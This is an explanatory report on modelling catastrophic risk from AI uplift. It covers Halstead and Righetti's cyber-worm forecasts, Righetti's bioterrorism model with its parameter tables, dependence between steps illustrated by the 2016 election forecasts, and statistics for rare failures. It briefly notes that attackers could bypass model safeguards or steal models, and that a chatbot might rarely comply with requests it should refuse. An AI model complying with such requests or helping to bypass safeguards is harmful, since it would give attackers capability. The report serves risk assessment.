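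The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either alternative would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since a well-resourced group could bypass the safeguards or steal the model. Stopping less skilled attackers would still matter in the risk model, where they make up most of the willing attackers. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough for defenders to find and fix the flaws, and some said the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit.

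Timing matters because AI can speed up writing a fix more easily than installing it. Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of users of popular software install a fix within two weeks to three months. They expect models that are better at writing exploits to raise the risk during that gap, but are unsure about the long-run effect.

Respondents also forecast when AI would reach the 25% mark. The study's summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think AI will probably reach the mark sooner, because respondents made these forecasts before Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. Mythos Preview turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

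When Halstead and Righetti finished the study in 2026, they did not think the mark had been reached. No exploit that Anthropic had reported met all four of their criteria, and the people who produced the exploits were experts with large computing budgets, not moderately skilled hackers. No one had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely downloadable version without those safeguards would be enough to reach the mark.

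## How many people cross the capability line

The 25% mark in the worm study is a share of hackers, but a benchmark score doesn't measure how many people could carry out an attack. To get that number from a score, an analyst has to estimate how skilled the potential attackers already are and how much the AI system would raise their skill. Election forecasters use a simple method for a similar problem with votes.

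### Uniform swing

Forecasters often turn a national poll into a seat count by assuming the same swing in every constituency and recounting the winners, as Tufte did for the 1968 US House elections. Suppose a party fell 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15 points short of winning in five constituencies. Three extra points everywhere would win it two of those seats, the next three would win one more, and the three after that would win none.

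The same count works for attackers. Everyone who might attempt an attack can be placed on one scale of skill, with a line at the level the attack requires. An AI system that raises everyone's skill by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the line, so the only people it adds to the count are those who were just below the line.

The table assumes that skill follows a bell curve and that AI lowers the line by half a standard deviation.

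| Where the line starts | Able before | Able after | Newly able, per million people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above average | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4,900 | 4.6-fold |
| 2 above average | 2.3% | 6.7% | 44,000 | 2.9-fold |
| At the average | 50% | 69% | 191,000 | 1.4-fold |
| 2 below average | 97.7% | 99.4% | 17,000 | 1.02-fold |

The same help adds the most people above the capability line when about 50% are already above it, and multiplies their number the most when almost none are. The chance of completing a single task follows the same pattern. For a catastrophic attack, the line is probably so high that few people start above it, and even a large multiplication can leave capable people rare.

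Skill in real populations is also more clustered than a bell curve suggests. If trained biologists form one cluster and everyone else forms another well below it, the capability line can fall most of the way between them while adding few people. Once it reaches the lower cluster, a small further drop can add a great many. An analyst therefore needs to know roughly how many people are in each cluster.

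### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes this kind of count for one narrow scenario. An individual, or a group of up to five people with no state or terrorist organization behind them, builds a virus and causes an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. His model multiplies six numbers:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

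Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. The table gives his best guesses assuming no further AI progress, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
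| People with enough money to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Could build the virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Of those, would succeed at the rest | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

The number of people is the least uncertain of these inputs. Righetti starts with US degree records, estimates how many degree holders are of working age and could pay for equipment, and scales the result up to the world.

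Laboratory success is much harder to estimate, partly because people give up. Righetti assumes that the number of people still working halves each time the duration doubles, so 32% of those who put in a month last three months and 8% last a year. He bases the chance of success after a given time on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Together, these figures imply that people who work for at least six months account for 85% of the successes. The graduates closest to the capability line are therefore the most persistent, and to bring many more people across it, AI would have to help those who normally quit within three to six months.

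Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. Righetti's summary table labels this row as the share who would still be "caught or otherwise stopped", but his section on the parameter uses the figures as success rates. If 26% were the share of graduates who got caught, his best guesses would give over 230,000 capable people. Treating the figures as success rates gives about 98,000, close to the 89,000 he reports. His text also mentions 50% for novices, which fits the 89,000 less well. The totals need not match exactly, because his come from simulations that draw every input from its range.

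The last two inputs are the same for all three groups. Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic (10% to 40%). He puts the average toll at 2.5 million deaths (0.1 to 10 million), based on the record of natural epidemics.

In the simulations, these inputs give a 0.15% yearly probability of an epidemic (range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 2,000 expected deaths a year (range 146 to 35,000).

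### From 0.15% to 1%

Righetti then asks what would happen if an AI system produced two test results. In the first, a randomized trial, AI enables ten percentage points more science graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, slightly fewer novices finished with AI than without it. In the second, expert judges give AI-assisted attack plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

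With both results and no new safeguards, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000 (range 206,000 to 4.87 million). The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%), and expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000).

The ten percentage points account for only part of that increase. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of the PhDs, that it raises everyone else's to 1%, and that a better chance of success doubles intent in the two less expert groups. The next table adds these changes one at a time, using his best guesses.

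| Change | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| 11% of science graduates can do the laboratory work, up from 1% | 0.47% |
| 40% of PhDs can, up from 20% | 0.58% |
| 1% of everyone else can, up from 0.05% | 0.68% |
| Intent doubles among science graduates and everyone else | 1.13% |

The change the trial would measure triples the risk. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the last row, which no capability evaluation measures. The planning help doesn't appear because Righetti assumes it roughly offsets the lower average ability of people who only just cross the line in the laboratory. Without help, they would fail more often at everything else than people who could already do the work.

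The ten-point increase may be too high. Trial participants have a reason to stay for the full three months, but by Righetti's own figures, only about a third of attackers who put in a month would last that long. A ten-point increase in a trial might therefore mean an increase of only three or four points among real attackers, unless AI also made the work faster or kept people from giving up.

Assuming a uniform swing gives a rough check on the help Righetti assumes for the other groups. On a bell curve, the science graduates' rise from 1% to 11% is a shift of 1.1 standard deviations. The same shift would take the PhDs from 20% to 60% and everyone else from 0.05% to 1.4%. Righetti's figures of 40% and 1% are lower, so by this measure his AI system helps science graduates the most. A uniform swing would raise the yearly probability from 1.1% to about 1.3%, a small difference compared with the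 uncertainty in the inputs.

#### Who the attackers would be

The same best guesses show how much of the risk comes from each group.

| | Capable people before | Capable people after | Share of risk before | Share of risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 39,000 | 76% | 21% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 20% | 61% |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 3% | 18% |

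Before the change, PhDs make up a fifth of the capable people but account for three quarters of the risk, because Righetti considers them ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack. Afterwards, most of the risk comes from science graduates. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to attack.

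The shift depends on assuming that an attack by a graduate would be as dangerous as one by a PhD. One reviewer of the model expected that molecular biologists with PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm. Even at 100 times, PhDs would account for over 95% of expected deaths after the change, and expected deaths would roughly double instead of rising sevenfold.

#### The reviewers' estimates

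Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Their estimates were similar to Righetti's or somewhat lower.

| Median estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability before | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly probability after | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year before | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
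| Expected deaths per year after | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The six experts on their own expected a smaller change. Their median number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and their median probability from 0.2% to 0.6%.

All 11 reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which probably pulled their answers toward his. Williams and colleagues surveyed people who had not read the draft, and on the closest comparable questions their median estimate rose from about 0.3% to about 2%. Righetti thinks these figures are higher partly because they include laboratory accidents. The survey and the model agree fairly well on the size of the increase, but both rely on judgements about events that have never happened.

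### Capability without intent

More capable people means more attacks only if some of them want to cause an epidemic. Righetti's best guesses, which include estimates of intent, imply only about one attempt by a capable person every 130 years before the change and one every 18 years after it.

Nobody can observe the rate of intent directly, so Righetti compares it with rates of other events. A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which someone sought a biological agent other than a toxin. He gets about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year from this and similar records, and about 0.1 from plots to assassinate US presidents. The survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, and he suspects some respondents misread the question.

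Public records can miss most of the people who intend to carry out an attack. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he spoke to believed more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the number of public incidents. Police may not publicize the plots they stop, and abandoned plots may never become known.

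The model's rates also imply more activity than has been recorded. If those rates apply to everyone in the three groups, two or three people a year spend at least a month on such a project, and almost all of them fail. The database has fewer than one case every two years. Whether those failures exist hardly affects the baseline, since they kill nobody. But AI could turn some of them into successes, so an error in their number could greatly affect the estimate of harm once people have AI's help.

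The uncertainty about PhDs has a different effect. The next table varies only their intent, from the bottom to the top of Righetti's range.

| PhDs who would try, per million per year | Probability before | Probability after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 19-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.7-fold |

If the most skilled people are also the most willing to cause harm, the baseline risk is already high and helping novices changes it less. Several reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalized, while two thought they were more likely.

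Capability and intent may also be linked. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Righetti therefore doubles intent in the AI scenario, though three reviewers did not raise it. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only laboratory success among science graduates rises, to about 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

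### When attackers copy each other

The analysis so far assumes that each person decides alone. Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks, for instance because arrest is less likely in a larger crowd.

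His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would stop at one person because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

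*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule. Everyone joins only if more than L people have thresholds of L or less, for every L from zero up to one below the size of the group. The changed crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

Lack of skill can break the chain in the same way. Suppose the person with threshold 1 is willing to join but unable to. The other thresholds are still 0 and 2 to 99, so only one person acts. If an AI system gives the person with threshold 1 the missing ability, the number of participants rises from 1 to 100. In this extreme case, a tool that makes one more person in a hundred capable could multiply the harm a hundredfold.

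Much of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes act too early, hold back or drop out, a single gap in the thresholds no longer reliably stopped the crowd, and outcomes became easier to predict. A little randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and this was more likely in larger groups.

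Riots are also a poor model for lone attackers, who work in secret and learn about each other mainly from the news. A simpler calculation suits them better. Suppose every attack prompts ten people to attempt their own. If 5% of them are capable, each attack leads on average to half an attack, which leads to a quarter of one, and so on, for a total of two attacks including the first. If 9% are capable, the total is ten, whereas a straight line through the totals for 0% and 5% would predict fewer than three. At 10%, each attack leads on average to one more, and the series continues until something else stops it.

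The evidence that attackers copy each other comes mostly from other kinds of violence. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and individuals without links to any group carried out about half. These attackers may have been imitating each other, or they may have been reacting separately to the same wars and propaganda.

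There is little evidence about imitation of biological attacks, because no terrorist has yet succeeded with an infectious virus for others to copy. COVID-19 showed the world what a pandemic can do, yet it doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda. One of Righetti's reviewers thought the pandemic would put people off. Lone attackers may react differently from organizations, and a deliberate epidemic might inspire people in a way that a natural one did not. Imitation is therefore a reason to raise the upper bound of a risk estimate, but there is too little evidence to say by how much.

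### When a straight line is good enough

If people decide independently and intent stays fixed, the yearly probability of an epidemic in Righetti's model rises linearly with the share of people who can do the laboratory work, because attacks are so rare that two almost never happen in the same year. Each extra percentage point of science graduates who can do this work means 200,000 more people who could build the virus, about 52,000 of whom would also succeed at the remaining steps. At the baseline rate of intent, that adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly probability.

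This works because the success rate in an uplift trial already measures the share of people who are capable. The nonlinearity comes earlier, in the relationship between what the AI system can do and how many people succeed with it. Suppose each new model raises science graduates' ability by the same amount, 0.55 standard deviations. The share who can do the laboratory work then rises from 1% to 4%, 11% and 25%, so three equal improvements add about 3, 7 and 14 percentage points.

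The straight line also holds only if trial participants resemble potential attackers. A trial with novices provides little evidence about PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. If intent rises with the chance of success, attacks increase faster than in a straight line. In the extreme case where intent rises in proportion to the chance of success, doubling the share of capable people quadruples the number of attacks.

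Within those limits, a developer could compare two models in the same trial and reasonably treat eight points of uplift as adding twice as much risk as four. This reasoning would not work for VCT gains of eight and four points, because nobody knows how many more people would cross the capability line with each point gained.

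## When successes and errors move together

The 11% chance of completing ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, is correct only if the steps are independent. In a real attack, steps often succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and they note that most current risk models assume independence anyway.

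Suppose an evaluator thinks an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a 99% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 61% chance. The average chance of success per step is still 80%. A strong system completes all ten steps 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a weak one 0.7% of the time (0.61¹⁰). The evaluator's estimate should be halfway between the two, about 46%, which is more than four times the estimate if the steps were independent.

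The system's strength is a common factor, a hidden quantity that raises or lowers the chance of success on all the steps together. The table shows how the result depends on the gap between the weak and strong cases. The average success rate is 80% per step in every row.

| Weak system, per step | Strong system, per step | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 90% | 19% |
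| 65% | 95% | 31% |
| 61% | 99% | 46% |

Even in the last row, the correlation between any two steps is only about 0.23, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. A small test could easily miss a correlation that weak.

### All of the steps or any of the scenarios

A common factor makes it more likely that every step in an attack succeeds, but less likely that at least one of several attacks happens. If ten attack scenarios are independent and each has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is 65%. If instead half of all years are dangerous, with a 19% chance for each scenario, and the other half are quiet, with a 1% chance, then the chance of at least one is 88% in a dangerous year and 10% in a quiet one, or 49% on average. The expected number of attacks is one a year in both cases, but the common factor concentrates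 them in fewer years. The chance of three or more in the same year rises from 7% to 15%.

Dependence matters much less when all the scenarios are rare. The chance that at least one happens is no lower than the chance of the most likely scenario and no higher than the sum of all the chances. In Halstead and Righetti's model of computer worms, the total yearly chance across the five classes of attacker is therefore between 2.9% and 4.3%, however the classes are linked. The limits are much wider for a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time.

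Multiplying the separate chances of success at each step can also overstate the risk. For example, if a fast method of completing one step sets off alarms, success at that step makes the later ones harder.

Repeated attempts involve both effects. On a single attempt, the system that may be strong or weak has a 46% chance of success, compared with 11% for the independent chain. Over ten attempts, its chance of at least one success rises only to 53%, while the independent chain's rises to 68%, because a system that is weak on the first attempt is weak on all ten.

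Defenders can make the same mistake when they multiply failure rates. If three safeguards each fail against 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, all three fail against one attack in a thousand. But suppose 5% of attacks use a trick that beats each safeguard 80% of the time. Each safeguard can still fail against 10% of attacks overall, but all three now fail against 2.6% of attacks, 26 times as many. Murray and colleagues warn about similar assumptions in attempts to quantify safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

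### The 2016 presidential forecasts

Forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election show how much one assumption about shared errors can matter. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, so forecasters had to combine polls from many states. The forecasters had similar polls and all favored Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump, but they gave her widely different probabilities of winning.

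The election site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6% chance of winning the 2016 presidential election, according to Arnold Barnett's *Epic Fail?* in Chance. The New York Times (2016) gave Clinton an 85% chance, and HuffPost (2016) gave her 98%. Drew Linzer's model for Daily Kos gave her 88%, according to his Votamatic article *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016). Sam Wang of Princeton gave her 98% to 99% two days before the vote and 93% in *Final Projections 2016*.

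| Forecast | Clinton's chance | Treatment of shared polling error |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | Linked the states' results and allowed for large errors |
| Daily Kos | 88% | Linzer judged a large error in the same direction everywhere to be unlikely |
| Princeton, final | 93% | One national error of about 1.1 points |
| HuffPost | 98% | A national margin of error, widened for undecided voters |
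| Princeton, two days earlier | 98–99% | One national error of well under 1 point |

The method Wang (2016) explains in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* makes the effect easy to calculate. He first combined the state polls as if their errors were independent. He then measured Clinton's lead as the number of points by which every poll would have to move toward Trump to produce a tie. Finally, he allowed for a single error shared by all the states, drawn from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve that makes extreme values more likely than a normal curve does. Clinton's chance of winning was the chance that this shared error would not erase her lead.

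His final lead for Clinton was 2.2 points. The table keeps that lead fixed and changes only the size of the shared error.

| Shared error | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 0.8 points | 96% |
| 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2 points | 82% |
| 4 points | 69% |

The last row is close to FiveThirtyEight's 71%. Wang's site, the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), later estimated that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty was equivalent to about 4 points. The assumed uncertainty alone can therefore account for most of the difference between the two forecasts.

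The day after the 2016 election, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five. He had reduced the problem to one parameter, but he wrote that "it's still essential to do a good job with that one parameter". According to the Princeton Election Consortium, he planned to set the parameter at 2 points for the 2020 election.

#### Why the polls were wrong together

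Linzer reports on Votamatic that in 2016 Trump beat the state polling averages by 5 points on average and won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he had trailed by 5 to 7 points. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) found causes that affected many polls at once. Voters who decided in the last week favored Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in Florida and Pennsylvania. Many state pollsters also sampled too many college graduates, who were more likely to support Clinton, and didn't adjust for it. Averaging more polls with the same flaw doesn't remove it. When Linzer took out the two largest pollsters, which supplied 29% of his data, his forecast hardly changed.

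Before the election, Linzer had argued that state errors were less correlated than people might expect. In 2012, Barack Obama had done better than his polls in eight of the 15 close states and Mitt Romney in the other seven. But all the states in one election provide only one observation of the national error, which may have been small that year, so the 15 results were weaker evidence than their number suggested.

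Agreement between different kinds of evidence can mislead in the same way. *Election forecasting updating error* (Gelman, 2016) describes a model that linked the states' polling errors. But when Gelman and a colleague updated it with early-voting tallies, they ignored the correlations in the new data, which produced a false sense of near-certainty. Capability evaluations can also share flaws. If a poor test setup lowers a model's scores on five benchmarks, those scores are not independent reasons for reassurance.

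#### Three states, two directions

Barnett works through the three states that decided the election. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 23% chance in Pennsylvania, 21.1% in Michigan and 16.5% in Wisconsin. Multiplied together, these give him one chance in 125 of winning all three.

Barnett estimates the link between Pennsylvania and Wisconsin from the previous 12 elections, in which the two states voted for the same candidate 10 times. That puts the chance of a split at 2/12, or 16.7%. Trump's chances in the two states add up to 39.5%, which counts a double win twice and a split once. Subtracting the 16.7% chance of a split leaves 22.8%, and half of that gives an 11.4% chance of a double win, compared with 3.8% if the two results were independent. Similar calculations for all three states give the following.

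| Trump wins | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| All three states | 1 in 125 | About 1 in 9 |
| At least one | 49% | About 1 in 3 |

Trump won 260 electoral votes elsewhere, so he needed only one of the three states. Taken alone, the link between the three lowered his chance of winning at least one. But to reach 260 he also had to win Florida and North Carolina, where he trailed by about 2 points in Linzer's averages, and a shared error in his favor made it more likely that he would win those as well.

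The forecasts differed in more than how they treated dependence. Barnett also simulated the election from Real Clear Politics polling averages, treating the states as independent, and Trump won in 29% of the runs. Those averages put Trump close to a majority, with an expected 259 electoral votes and a standard deviation of 17. If shared errors had doubled that spread, his chance would have risen only to about 39%. For an outcome two standard deviations away, doubling the spread raises the chance from 2% to 16%. Shared errors therefore matter most for outcomes that look very unlikely, as a catastrophe usually does.

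### Average inputs and average risk

An analyst who is unsure about an input might calculate the risk from its average value. This works if the relationship is a straight line. On a curve that bends upward, the average of the results is higher than the result for the average input, and on one that bends downward it is lower. This is Jensen's inequality. For an upward-bending curve f and an uncertain input X, it says

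average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X)

In the simplest case, an attack has two steps, each with the same uncertain chance of success, p. The chance of completing both is p², and

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

If p is equally likely to be 99% or 61%, its average is 0.8 and its variance is 0.036. The chance of completing both steps is the square of the average plus the variance, 0.64 + 0.036, or about 68%. Squaring the average alone would give 64%.

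The S-shaped curve from item response theory bends upward at the bottom and downward at the top. In the next table, the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty takes one of two equally likely values. Each extra unit of this gap multiplies the odds of success by 2.7.

| Possible gaps | Chance at the average gap | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| −6 or −2 | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| −2 or 2 | 50% | 50% |
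| 2 or 6 | 98.2% | 93.9% |

For the hardest task, the risk calculated from the model's average ability is less than a third of the correct figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the model is better than expected. A better test could show which of the two ability values is correct, and the estimate would then either double or fall to 0.2%.

Models that only multiply their inputs are an exception, since the average of a product equals the product of the averages if the inputs are independent. But experts' best guesses are often closer to medians than to averages. Suppose a model multiplies two uncertain rates. Each is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% range from a tenth of the best guess to ten times it. The average of each rate is then about 2.7 times its best guess. The average result is about 7 times the product of the best guesses if the two rates are independent,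 and about 50 times if both guesses are always too high or too low by the same factor.

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the range of each input through a model. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and a range for each input, then fit a probability distribution to them. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce an average and a range for the risk. Combining the lowest values of all the inputs, and then the highest, would give too wide a range unless the inputs move together.

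Drawing each input separately in a simulation still amounts to assuming independence, just as multiplication does. One partial remedy is for each run to use a single expert's answers to all the questions, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together.

### Building the links into a model

The simplest way to represent dependence is a common ability factor, as in the ten-step example. The analyst chooses a few possible levels of ability, calculates the chance that the whole attack succeeds at each level, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each level is. Using the curve from item response theory also allows the steps to differ in difficulty.

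This adds little to the model except the spread of ability, but the result can depend heavily on that spread. In the ten-step example, changing the spread moved the result from 11% to 46%, and an evaluator may have little evidence about which spread is right. A single factor can also miss links within smaller groups. Wang's model had a national swing but no regional links, such as one between the Rust Belt states. He acknowledged this in comments on the Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20* (2016). Similarly, general coding skill might link success on most steps of a cyberattack but do little for manual skill in a laboratory.

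The strength of the links between particular outcomes is hard to set correctly. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) criticizes FiveThirtyEight's model for that year's election for linking some states too weakly. In the simulations in which Trump won California, he won the election only 60% of the time, although a Republican who carried California would almost certainly have won nearly everywhere else. Examining a model's extreme cases is an easy way to check its assumptions about dependence.

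#### Conditional probabilities

The analyst can instead estimate each step's chance of success for attackers who have completed the earlier steps, as the product rule requires. In the ten-step example, these chances are 80% for the first step, 85% for the second and 89% for the third. They reach 98.5% for the tenth, because by then a weak system has almost certainly failed. Multiplying all ten gives 46%, without any reference to a common factor.

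These numbers are harder to obtain than separate success rates. If an evaluator tested many systems of this kind on the tenth step alone, 80% would pass. The right figure, 98.5%, applies only to systems that have completed the first nine steps, and few test runs may get that far. Running the whole attack in a simulation avoids the multiplication, but it requires a realistic and safe simulation.

#### Bayesian networks

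The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each uncertain quantity to the quantities it directly affects. Each quantity has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. In the ten-step example, an arrow would run from the system's strength to each of the ten steps.

New evidence can also update the network's estimates. Suppose an evaluator tests the system once on one step. If the system succeeds, the probability that it is strong rises from 50% to 62%, and the estimated chance that it completes the whole attack on a fresh attempt rises from 46% to 56%. If it fails, the probability that it is strong falls to 2.5%, and the chance of a complete attack falls to 3%. In a model with independent steps and fixed chances, neither result would change the estimates for the other nine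 steps.

Jackson and colleagues describe a separate proposal, also led by Jackson, to use such a network to set risk thresholds in cybersecurity. The network represents the wider system of capabilities, defenses and other conditions that determine whether an AI-enabled threat crosses a limit, whereas the scenario models of Murray and colleagues follow individual attacks step by step. Its output is a probability that could trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. Because the network includes defenses, it can show how strengthening them would change that probability.

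A very small version with invented numbers shows how this could work.

| AI capability | Defenders install fixes | Chance that yearly damage exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| High | Slowly | 30% |
| High | Quickly | 5% |
| Low | Slowly | 2% |
| Low | Quickly | 1% |

If high and low capability are equally likely and there is a 60% chance that defenders act quickly, the chance of exceeding the limit is 8.2%. If an evaluation then establishes that capability is high, the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 15%, and a rule that requires a pause above 10% would apply. If defenders could raise their chance of acting quickly to 90%, the risk would fall to 7.5% and the rule would no longer apply, even though the AI system was just as capable.

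Real networks need far more numbers. A quantity with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to estimate many of those numbers from little data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

### Simple models and groups of models

Even without a full network, the number of possible correlations grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. In general, n parameters have n(n−1)/2 pairs. Trying to estimate every correlation might add more uncertainty than the extra detail removes. Participants in the workshop behind the paper also doubted that such poor data justified complex models, because the detail can make an estimate look more accurate than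 it is.

This is a good argument for leaving out details that hardly affect the answer, but a small model still needs the right parameters. Wang had criticized FiveThirtyEight for using so many parameters that uncertainty could build up. His own model had very few, but its one estimate of shared error made its forecast more certain than the evidence justified.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend ensembles, which are groups of models built on different assumptions. If the models give similar results, the analyst can be more confident in them, and if the results differ, the analyst can look for the assumptions responsible. Models with very different damage estimates may still rank the same safeguard first, which can be enough for choosing between safeguards. Weather forecasters average their models, weighting each by its past accuracy. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, so any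 weights would rest mostly on judgement.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share data. In 2016 the poll-based forecasts all favored Clinton, and Votamatic concluded that "every model was wrong in the same way". Before the result, Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) had advised readers to average the models and discard FiveThirtyEight and Princeton as outliers. Averaging the five final forecasts gives Clinton an 87% chance. Without those two, the average rises to 90%, because one of them allowed the most for a shared error.

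The gain from adding models is easy to calculate if their errors are equally large and equally correlated. With n models and a correlation of r, the variance of their average is the variance of one model multiplied by

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r

Averaging the estimates of ten models with independent errors cuts the variance to a tenth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models cuts it only to 55%, about the same as averaging two independent ones, and adding more models can never bring it below half. A new model helps more if it uses evidence the others don't, such as incident records instead of benchmark scores.

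## Rare failures at scale and the size of the harm

Some failures are so rare that testing is likely to miss them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably miss the problem, but ten billion prompts in real use would trigger it about a hundred times. Not every such failure leads to harm, since the person asking may never act on the answer.

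### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can then find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model never fails in 1,000 test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it entered the medical literature in 1975.

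| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100 million |
| 299 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The first three rows use figures from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and the last comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). These are upper limits rather than estimates, so the true rate could be zero. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

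An evaluation that finds no failures provides much more evidence about common failures than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If an evaluator initially considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, 520 prompts without a failure reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%.

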